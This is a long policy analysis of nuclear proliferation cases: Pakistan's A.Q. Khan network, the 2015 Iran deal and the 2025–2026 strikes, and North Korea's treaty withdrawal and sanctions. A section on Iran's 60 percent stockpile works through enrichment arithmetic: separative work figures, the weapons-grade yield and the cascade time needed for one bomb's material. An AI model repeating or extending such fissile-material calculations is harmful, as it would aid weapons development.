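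The waivers only partly explain why the United States failed to constrain Pakistan. In March 1979, when aid was about to stop and there was not yet a war in Afghanistan to consider, senior State Department officials already rated the prospects of constraining Pakistan as poor. Pakistani leaders told them that a nuclear capability was a matter of national survival. An American envoy said European allies had "little enthusiasm" for taking an equally hard line. Still, because the United States suspended penalties whenever it needed Pakistan's help, it never tested how much Pakistan would have endured.

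### Khan's customers

As early as July 1979, CIA analysts speculated that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq. They were right about Libya. Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran from the late 1980s, to Libya from about 1990 and to North Korea from the mid-1990s.

Libya is the best documented of the three, because it opened its programme to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes a first meeting in January 1984, at which Khan offered centrifuge technology. The Libyans turned it down because they thought their industry could not handle it. Between 1989 and 1991 they bought information from Khan and decided they had overpaid. They resumed dealings in 1995, received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and from 2000 ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. The network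 also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

The network's organisers subcontracted most of the work on this equipment outside Pakistan, and the IAEA traced manufacturers and shippers to 13 countries. Eight of these countries, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, belonged to the NSG by the time the large deliveries began in 2002. Khan could supply the design and the knowledge of how the parts fitted together, which companies in NSG countries could not openly sell.

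Even so, Libya never enriched any uranium. The parts for the advanced machines arrived without rotors, and the IAEA found that Libya could not make weapon components. A secondary supplier can save a buyer years of design work, but the buyer still needs engineers. Iran and North Korea had engineers, so the sales helped them far more.

The network collapsed in 2003. IAEA inspectors pressed Iran to say where its equipment came from, and in October Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. In December Libya renounced its programme and named its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and took full responsibility. General Pervez Musharraf, then president, pardoned him the next day.

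Outsiders had been slow to see Pakistan as a seller. American officials raised suspicions with Islamabad in 2000, but the CIA's regular unclassified reports to Congress never listed Pakistan among the key suppliers. In 2001, Ellis named Russia, China and North Korea as the most significant secondary suppliers.

It is still disputed how much the Pakistani government knew about Khan's sales. Soldiers guarded his laboratory, and he reportedly told investigators that several army chiefs, including Musharraf, had known of the dealings with North Korea. But Khan had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, and he grew rich from the sales, which fits the official story of private greed. The Congressional Research Service calls the evidence of official involvement largely circumstantial, though it thinks Khan must have had some help from the military. The answer matters for policy because other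 governments can threaten or pay a state that sells on purpose, but a state that cannot control its own scientists may be unable to keep a promise to stop.

### What a secondary supplier does to a closed group of sellers

A secondary supplier, such as Pakistan, is a country that was once denied a technology and now sells or gives it to others. Pakistan had signed neither the NPT nor the NSG's guidelines, so the treaty's export rule and the group's notices of refused sales did not apply to it. In Gheorghe's terms, Pakistan was a seller that the great powers could not bring into the cartel. It also sold the most sensitive technology, which the established exporters had largely agreed to withhold.

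Denial helped create Khan's network. Kerr notes in *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* that Khan built it from contacts he made while buying for Pakistan's own programme. If Pakistan had been able to order a complete enrichment plant under safeguards, it would not have needed so many middlemen. But exporters denied India the same technology for longer, and India did not sell it on. Khan's reasons for selling were money, defiance of the West and perhaps state policy.

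One of governments' two main responses was the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003. Participating countries agree to use their own laws to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons technology. The initiative is voluntary, and Pakistan has not joined. It creates no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and individuals, and to control exports of related goods. Unlike the NPT and the NSG's guidelines, it binds Pakistan, which sat on the Council at the time and voted for it. Its weaknesses are that it leaves enforcement to each government and does not forbid one government from selling to another.

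Neither measure can do much about information. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form, and nobody knows how many copies remain.

### Have the sales stopped?

No nuclear sale by Pakistan since 2004 has come to light. Pakistan has also tightened its export controls and its monitoring of nuclear staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*. Oneindia's *Instability in Pakistan raises fears of nuclear diversion* quotes a warning from the same research service that instability in the country made it uncertain whether these reforms would last.

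The lack of reported sales is encouraging but weak evidence. Khan sold to Iran for years before anyone outside could prove it. Demand has also fallen, since Libya has disarmed and Iran and North Korea make their own centrifuges. The real test would be whether Pakistan refused a rich new customer that had a good relationship with Islamabad.

Some evidence suggests that the restraint is genuine. Pakistan needed its own bomb against India, but it did not need Khan's exports, which endangered its aid and reputation. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, Musharraf grew suspicious of Khan after taking power in 1999, worried that the sales would spoil his chances of getting American sanctions lifted, and pushed him out of the laboratory in March 2001. An American official said in 2005 that Pakistan might help keep nuclear parts from Iran but would never help stop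 its own purchases. Penalties may therefore have had some effect on the sales but almost none on the bomb. Any effect on the sales was slow, since parts were still reaching Libya almost two years after Khan lost the laboratory.

Pakistan's history mostly supports the view that a country's motives determine whether it builds the bomb. Pakistan started its programme out of fear of India, and that fear outlasted every change in American policy. Export controls delayed the programme by perhaps two years, but by the time Williamson made that estimate, Washington had stopped using the delay to press Pakistan. Nobody seriously tried a bargain. In April 1977 the State Department proposed offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid and finance for a French reactor if he gave up the reprocessing plant. Carter objected to much of the package, and in July the army overthrew Bhutto.

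## Can a deal or an attack limit a country that makes its own centrifuges? Iran

Iran bought its first centrifuge technology from Khan's network and was making its own machines by the late 2000s. Other governments have since tried to limit its nuclear programme with sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated deal and two bombing campaigns. Iran is the fullest test of what can restrain a government once export controls are mostly ineffective.

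| Date | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium | Highest enrichment | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About 160 | Laboratory traces | About 1% | Years |
| November 2013 | About 19,000, half of them running | About 5,000 kg | 20% | 2–3 months |
| January 2016 | About 6,100 | Under 203 kg | 3.67% | About a year |
| May 2018 | About 6,100 | About 120 kg | 3.67% | About a year |
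| June 2025 | Over 20,000 | 9,875 kg | 60% | About a week or less |
| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The centrifuge and uranium figures for June 2025 come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The breakout times are American government estimates and cover only the time needed to produce the nuclear material, so building a weapon would take longer.

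### From a suspension to 19,000 centrifuges

Inspectors first saw the enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, after an exile group revealed it. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has always insisted its nuclear programme is peaceful. In October 2003, seven months after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment.

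The Europeans hoped to make the suspension permanent. In March 2005 Iran offered instead to start with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The Europeans insisted on none, and Iran began enriching again in early 2006. In 2015 the same three governments accepted a deal that left Iran with twice as many centrifuges as it had proposed in 2005. This fits Volpe's argument that a country can most easily make a believable promise while its programme is small.

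Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed sanctions. From about 2006 to 2013, Iran went from 164 centrifuges in a single cascade to about 19,000. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

Much heavier sanctions followed in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, but the country kept installing centrifuges for another year. It then froze most of the programme in an interim agreement in November 2013.

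By then, Iranian voters had elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and American negotiators had signalled in secret talks that Iran could keep some enrichment. The sanctions did more damage than Iran had expected because so many countries joined in, which is one of the conditions under which Miller expects sanctions to work. They probably made relief valuable enough to trade for, but Iran accepted a limit only once the offer improved.

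### What Iran still had to import

Iran made centrifuge parts in its own workshops, but for years it looked abroad for the materials, mainly carbon fibre and maraging steel, a very strong alloy. It also sought foreign vacuum pumps, valves, magnets and electronics.

Despite shortages, Iran built large numbers of the IR-1, its version of an outdated Pakistani machine. The shortages seem to have held back its better models, which have carbon-fibre rotors and do several times as much work. Iran had been testing one of these, the IR-2m, for several years but had installed only about 1,000 by late 2013. Design problems may explain some of that delay.

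Export controls still limited the quality of Iran's centrifuges before the 2015 deal, but this constraint had largely faded by the early 2020s. Iran began making rotors from carbon fibre that inspectors had not been monitoring, and it installed thousands of advanced machines while under harsher American sanctions than before. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium had grown in only three months. By 2025, export controls no longer seemed to limit Iran's centrifuges much.

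### How the 2015 deal worked

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The American negotiators wanted to lengthen the breakout time to a year.

To achieve that, they limited the number of machines and the uranium Iran could feed into them. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 4,800 units when starting from natural uranium. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 machines, which could do about 4,550 units a year at roughly 0.9 units each. Starting from the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved Iran about a fifth of the work, but rearranging the cascades would have added some time.

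| Subject | Iran's commitment | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Approved purchases | Buy listed nuclear goods only through a dedicated channel | October 2025 |
| Centrifuges | Enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 machines, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | Stay at or below 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stockpile | Hold no more than 203 kg of uranium (300 kg as gas) | January 2031 |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Keep about 1,000 machines but no uranium | January 2031 |
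| Centrifuge production | Let inspectors monitor the making of rotors and bellows | January 2036 |
| Uranium concentrate | Let inspectors follow it from the mills | January 2041 |

Before the deal took effect in January 2016, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, because the original design would have produced plutonium suitable for bombs.

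Ordinary safeguards would have let inspectors track the uranium at Natanz, but not find out whether Iran was making spare centrifuges for a secret plant, the main worry with a country that builds its own. Under the deal, the IAEA therefore continuously monitored the equipment that made rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints inside some rotors. It could also monitor uranium concentrate leaving the mills. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to hide a mill, a workshop and a cascade at the same time.

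The deal in effect replaced a ban on sales with a supervised purchasing channel. A foreign company that wanted to sell Iran anything on the NSG's lists had to submit the sale to a committee of the deal's members, and the Security Council had the final say. Iran could buy what its permitted programme needed, and any listed item that arrived by another route was evidence of cheating. Companies submitted only a few dozen proposals, partly because many were wary of trading with Iran.

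In return, the Security Council and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped punishing foreign companies for buying Iranian oil or dealing with Iranian banks. Iran recovered tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds, and its oil exports roughly doubled. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, and many European banks stayed away because they feared that American policy would change.

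### Three years of compliance, then a gradual exit

The IAEA verified Iran's commitments from January 2016 and reported no general breach before May 2019. Iran slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected it both times. It was still within the limits on centrifuges, uranium and enrichment level on 8 May 2018, when President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal. Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. By November the United States had restored its sanctions on Iranian oil and banks.

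Iran stayed within the limits for another year while the Europeans tried, with little success, to keep trade going. Then it abandoned them in steps:

- In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- In January 2020 it declared that it no longer accepted any limit on the number of centrifuges.
- In January 2021 it enriched to 20 percent, and in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, to 60 percent.
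- In February 2021 it stopped the extra inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's remaining cameras.

The last step caused the IAEA to lose track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and the agency concluded that it could never reconstruct the count.

Each breach increased the pressure on other governments, but for most of this period Iran could reverse nearly all of its breaches by shipping out uranium and storing centrifuges, as it had in 2015. Talks on restoring the deal came close to success in 2022. One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no future U.S. president would leave the deal again, which President Joe Biden had no power to give. This was an example of Pauly's "assurance dilemma."

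### Did the deal work, or only postpone the problem?

The deal's supporters can point to the order of events. Iran's stock of enriched uranium fell from tonnes to little more than 100 kilograms and stayed there until a year after Iran lost most of the deal's benefits, then grew again. If fear of sanctions had been holding Iran back, their return in 2018 should have made it more cautious.

Critics reply that Iran gave up centrifuges but could still make them. It kept its engineers and continued to develop better centrifuges on a small scale, and within two years of first breaching the deal it had uranium enriched to 60 percent. The cap on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 even if no country had left the deal. Iran could then have legally built a much larger plant, which would have shortened its breakout time.

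The deal also had a drawback that critics noticed at the time. The agency's investigation of Iran's past secret work paused from 2015 to 2018 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025). It resumed in 2019 and led to a long dispute over places where Iran had handled undeclared nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says the agency's May 2025 findings included clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but none of a current secret weapons programme.

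Both sides have a point, but Iran's stockpile in June 2025 favours the case for the deal. If everyone had kept to it, Iran would have held at most 203 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, under inspection. It actually had almost 50 times as much, including enough at 60 percent for several bombs. The deal's limits on stockpile and enrichment level had more than five years left. It is unknown whether the members could have agreed on a successor by 2031, and the critics are right that the deal did not settle what would happen after the limits ended.

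### The attack of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran told the agency the same day that it intended to open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

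Satellite images analysed by the IAEA show heavy damage to all three working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The attackers also hit the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium into gas and metal, and workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by Albright's institute that the attack put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action. Israel says it also killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists.

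The attack went much further than the raid on Osirak, because Israel and the United States tried to destroy both the plants and the means of making replacements. The effect on Iran's knowledge is harder to judge. Killing senior scientists removes experience, but Iran had been developing centrifuges for over 30 years and had trained many others.

The attackers did not destroy or capture all the uranium. Iranian officials said afterwards that damage to the plants had stopped enrichment, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60 percent stockpile likely survived. Much of it was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which the IAEA names as a storage site for uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026).

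Inspectors left Iran by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran later told the agency that the attackers had also hit the Isfahan plant, but the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

### Snapback

The 2015 deal contained a penalty that Russia and China could not veto. If a participant in the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. Otherwise, the six earlier resolutions came back into force. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto the resolution to continue the relief.

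The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most Council members replied that Washington had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. They offered a delay if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

Iran made a partial concession on 9 September, when its foreign minister and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but the Europeans did not think it was enough. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the Council's 15 votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

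Snapback formally demands more of Iran than the deal did, because the restored UN resolutions require it to stop enriching altogether. The IAEA has resumed reporting on those resolutions. But Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and American sanctions already covered most of what the UN measures would hurt. The threat of snapback helped produce the Cairo agreement, which Iran then declared void partly because the threat was carried out. Iran formally terminated the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

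That leaves the Europeans without their main threat. They had to carry it out by October 2025 or lose the option, so Iran had little reason to think that partial cooperation would stop them.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi present to advise on verification. The last session was on 26 February. On 27 February the IAEA told its members that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

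Satellite images show less new damage to the nuclear sites than in 2025. The IAEA reported damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Something also struck a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. This time the attackers aimed mainly at Iran's leadership, air defences and missile forces.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) cites American officials as saying that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and that the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and could sell its oil freely. The negotiators left much for later, as AP's *Interim US-Iran Deal Leaves Tehran’s Nuclear Future Unresolved* (2026) shows. Attacks resumed within weeks and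 then stopped again.

By November, Qatar and Pakistan had proposed capping enrichment at 3.67 percent, the same level as in 2015, according to Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). The sourcing is weak, since Sputnik is a Russian state outlet summarizing a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya. Even if the report is accurate, the uranium remains a sticking point. Iran's security chief insists that it will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 Iran had sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia.

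### How 440.9 kilograms makes about ten bombs

The IAEA's latest report on Iran, circulated on 13 November 2026, still gives the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent as 440.9 kilograms. That figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. They normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since.

The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the rough amount needed for one bomb. At 60 percent enrichment, 42 kilograms of uranium contain about that much (42 × 0.60 = 25.2). Dividing 440.9 kilograms by 42 gives 10.5, the source of Grossi's figure of up to ten bombs.

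That sum leaves out the uranium-235 that Iran would lose in enriching further. If Iran enriched the whole stock to 90 percent and left waste at 20 percent, it would produce 440.9 × (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or about 252 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, containing about 227 kilograms of uranium-235. That is enough for nine bombs by the agency's measure, though a skilled designer could use less material in each.

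Going from 60 percent enriched uranium to 90 percent takes little additional work. Producing 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,300 separative work units. Enriching it further to 90 percent, leaving waste enriched to 20 percent, takes about 54 more, or roughly one percent of the total. Before the attack, Iran ran its advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow in cascades of up to 174. If each centrifuge does about five units a year, one such cascade could in theory finish the material for a bomb in a little over three weeks.

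So an attack can destroy 99 percent of Iran's 20,000 centrifuges and still leave enough, because the remaining 200 are slightly more than one cascade. Iran would no longer need a plant the size of Natanz, but it would have to dig out the uranium, install the cascade somewhere secret and then turn the product into metal, risking discovery at each stage. The last step is harder now that the metal plant at Isfahan is damaged.

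### Did force set Iran back, or hide the programme?

The attacks clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran added about 32 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium to its stockpile in the four weeks before the June 2025 attack. There is no public evidence that it has enriched any since, and rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges would take years. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, also finds no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a weapon. This lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because nobody has been able to check.

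Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls the strikes a major blow to both the programme and the system for verifying it. How much the bombing is to blame for the damage to verification is debatable. Iran had already stopped inspectors from monitoring centrifuge production in 2021, after the American exit. But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and counting the uranium days before the attack. They lost track of the uranium, which matters most now, because of the bombing.

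Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the threat of further attack. It complained to the agency about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, AP reports. A deputy foreign minister has also suggested that inspectors' findings could show Washington how well its weapons worked, according to Stephen N R. Iran may have less creditable reasons too, because uncertainty about the uranium gives it something to bargain with. Still, a government that expects more bombing has an obvious motive not to reveal where its remaining material is.

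The agency is now worried about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose location is undeclared. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network that the attackers bombed, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* considers Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, another candidate site for rebuilding every stage of centrifuge work, from parts to enrichment.

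The attackers have neither secured the uranium nor got Iran to agree not to rebuild, and either would make the case for force much stronger. The two countries went back to war within nine months, partly over the same programme, and both campaigns began during negotiations. This makes it harder to persuade Iranian leaders to accept a new deal, because they have seen that talking to Washington does not protect them from attack.

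### The debate over leaving the treaty

Iran is still a member of the NPT, and it has promised the IAEA in letters that it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. Domestic pressure to leave has grown. In September 2026 a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Later that month, the deputy speaker said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal.

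The call then spread beyond parliament. Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026) reports that the Assembly, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, wants the government to consider leaving the NPT. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) gives the state broadcaster's argument that safeguards have lost their credibility because they did not protect inspected sites from attack.

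Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, objects to the timing of withdrawal from the treaty, not to withdrawal itself. According to Vetogate's report on the proposal, he said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal, and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating the step could harm Iran further.

Withdrawal from the NPT would at first change little about what inspectors can see, because Bushehr is the only site they have visited since the June 2025 attack. But as a member, Iran must account to the IAEA for the missing uranium, and that duty would end three months after it gave notice under Article X. Iran would also lose any claim to the treaty's right to peaceful enrichment, which its diplomats have relied on for two decades, and it would become ineligible for new reactor sales under the NSG's rules. Most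 importantly, the United States and Israel would know from the announcement that they had three months to act.

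## Do sanctions restrain a country that has left the treaty? North Korea

Iranian politicians are debating whether to leave the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has been under UN sanctions ever since. Before it left, a deal with the United States stopped its plutonium production for eight years, so its programme is evidence of what both a deal and sanctions can do.

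### What the Agreed Framework froze

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon can make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. When IAEA inspectors began work in 1992, their measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea kept the inspectors out of two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The crisis lasted 18 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, and ended with the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

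North Korea agreed to freeze the small reactor, a partly finished reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bomb material. KEDO, the international consortium created to build them, also supplied 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to make up for the lost electricity. NTI lists other American promises, including formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, fewer barriers to trade, and an eventual exchange of ambassadors.

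The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that the freeze came first, followed by a full accounting of North Korea's nuclear material and then dismantlement. This order gave the United States an immediate halt to plutonium production, but left it for years without knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

The freeze held until December 2002, with inspectors stationed at Yongbyon throughout. In those eight years the small reactor could have produced nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium, more than the roughly 40 kilograms SIPRI estimates North Korea holds now. The two larger reactors could have produced much more, enough for nearly 30 bombs a year according to Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator. North Korea never finished either of them, even after the deal collapsed.

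### Why the deal broke down

The freeze did not cover centrifuges. The deal committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, but inspectors could not check compliance outside the frozen sites. In the 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan.

American officials confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002. They said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted to having a programme, which North Korea denied. In November KEDO's members stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors.

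By then the United States was also behind on its side of the deal. The first light-water reactor was due around 2003, but workers poured its first concrete only in August 2002. The two governments never opened the planned liaison offices, and Washington eased few trade restrictions before 2000. Defenders of the deal therefore see the centrifuges as North Korea's insurance because the United States was not delivering what it had promised. The timing somewhat weakens their argument, because Khan's dealings with North Korea began in the mid-1990s, when the deal was new and the oil was arriving.

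The decision to stop the oil is still hard to defend on technical grounds. In 2002 the centrifuges were years away from producing enough uranium for a bomb, while 8,000 used fuel rods containing several bombs' worth of plutonium were stored under seal at Yongbyon. North Korea began reprocessing the rods within months.

### How North Korea left the treaty

The withdrawal took ten years from the first notice, and North Korea used the earlier attempt to shorten the later one:

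- On 12 March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that Article X requires.
- On 11 June 1993, one day before the notice ran out, it suspended the withdrawal during talks with the United States.
- On 10 January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the old notice remained.
- On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement.
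- On 9 April 2003 the Council discussed the matter and took no action.

Many governments rejected the one-day argument because Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and resuming it a decade later. But even if they had prevailed, North Korea's withdrawal would have been delayed by only three months. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them, and the chairs of their conferences have kept its nameplate themselves to avoid a ruling.

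The Security Council had more power than the treaty's members because it can impose binding duties on any UN member. But it needed the consent of all five permanent members to do so, and China opposed pressuring North Korea. The United States was about to invade Iraq and preferred talks that included North Korea's neighbours.

The Council acted only after the first nuclear test, in October 2006. Resolution 1718 demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, return to the treaty and give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea therefore still had a legal duty to disarm after leaving the NPT, but now owed it to the Council. North Korea does not accept this duty. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA exposes secret new Pyonyang's uranium plant built to boost warheads* quotes North Korean diplomats as saying that the IAEA has no right to interfere in a nuclear weapons state "outside the NPT".

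### Who made the centrifuges?

In November 2010 North Korea showed a hall with 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon to visiting Americans, including Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The visitors could not tell where the parts had come from. Three years later Joshua Pollack, a nonproliferation consultant in Washington, and MIT's R. Scott Kemp presented evidence that North Korea had learned to make the crucial parts itself.

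They worked from public material. North Korean technical papers are numerous, hard to obtain and written in an archaic form of Korean, so they first looked at propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers. As Kemp told MIT News, this narrowed thousands of industrial sites and projects down to a handful, whose technical reports they then studied. Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts* describes what they found:

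- **Lathes:** State media photographs show flow-forming machines, which stretch a thick metal cylinder into a strong, thin-walled tube such as a centrifuge rotor.
- **Steel:** Propaganda and technical journals describe steelmaking that would suit a very strong alloy used in rotors, although they leave out the final step.
- **Pumps and electronics:** Scientific reports and patent awards cover vacuum pumps and devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors.
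- **Purchases:** North Korea imported many centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, but outsiders saw few such orders afterwards.

Pollack concluded that North Korea had the know-how by 2009 at the latest. If so, it could expand its enrichment plants without placing orders that other governments could block.

The evidence is circumstantial. Pollack, in *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, concedes that the machines in the photographs may have been making something else, perhaps weapon parts. Kemp said that North Korea had reached industrial scale in only some of the critical activities, and that other findings pointed only to laboratory work. In NPR's *Concerns Growing Over North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2013), Pollack says he knows of no attempt to buy the rotor steel abroad since the late 1990s, which could mean that North Korea makes it or that it hides its imports very well.

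Later events fit domestic production better than imports. *Recent Doubling of Floor Space at North Korean Gas Centrifuge Plant* (Albright and Avagyan 2013) reports from satellite images that the building Hecker visited had roughly doubled in size. North Korea has since added other plants. It would have been difficult to import parts for all of them without any large order being discovered.

### Losing sight of the programme

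Pollack and Kemp worried at least as much about intelligence as about supply. According to Kemp, American estimates of the programme rested largely on counting the imports that agencies observed. An analyst can roughly estimate the size of the plant from an order for 1,000 rotors and learn the design from a seized shipment, but can do neither if the rotors are made in a North Korean workshop.

This also makes a deal harder. Pollack warns in the Star Tribune that outsiders may never be confident they know where all the centrifuges are, which could make verifiable disarmament impossible. Inspectors could verify the 1994 freeze by watching a few large, well-known buildings, but that would not be enough to verify a freeze on centrifuges.

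The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. Under its previous head, Yukiya Amano, it said its knowledge was limited and declining, according to Good Morning America. It now relies heavily on satellites and what North Korea publishes. In 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing state media photographs of a June visit by the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, with satellite images of a building under construction.

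That method works at Yongbyon because satellites already watch it closely. In November 2026 Kim toured two more factories for nuclear material, one of them new, and photographs showed dense rows of what looked like centrifuges. Newsday's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that North Korea did not disclose the factories' locations.

### What the sanctions of 2006 to 2017 did

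At first, the Security Council aimed its sanctions mainly at North Korea's weapons programmes and the people who ran them. It began to target the wider economy only in 2016.

| Date | Main additions |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Bans on nuclear, missile and heavy-weapon goods, and on luxury goods for the elite |
| June 2009 | Ban on nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to investigate violations |
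| March 2013 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports, with a wide exception |
| November 2016 | A firm cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; a cap on refined oil imports |
| December 2017 | A much lower oil cap; ban on importing industrial machinery; workers abroad to return home by the end of 2019 |

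North Korea's foreign trade more than doubled between 2006 and 2014 despite the early sanctions, mostly through sales to China. The later sanctions cut its exports from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, by South Korean estimates, because China largely enforced the bans.

Weapons work did not show a matching fall. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017, the last by far the most powerful. After the toughest sanctions were in place, the UN's expert panel still found that the nuclear and missile programmes "remain intact", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*.

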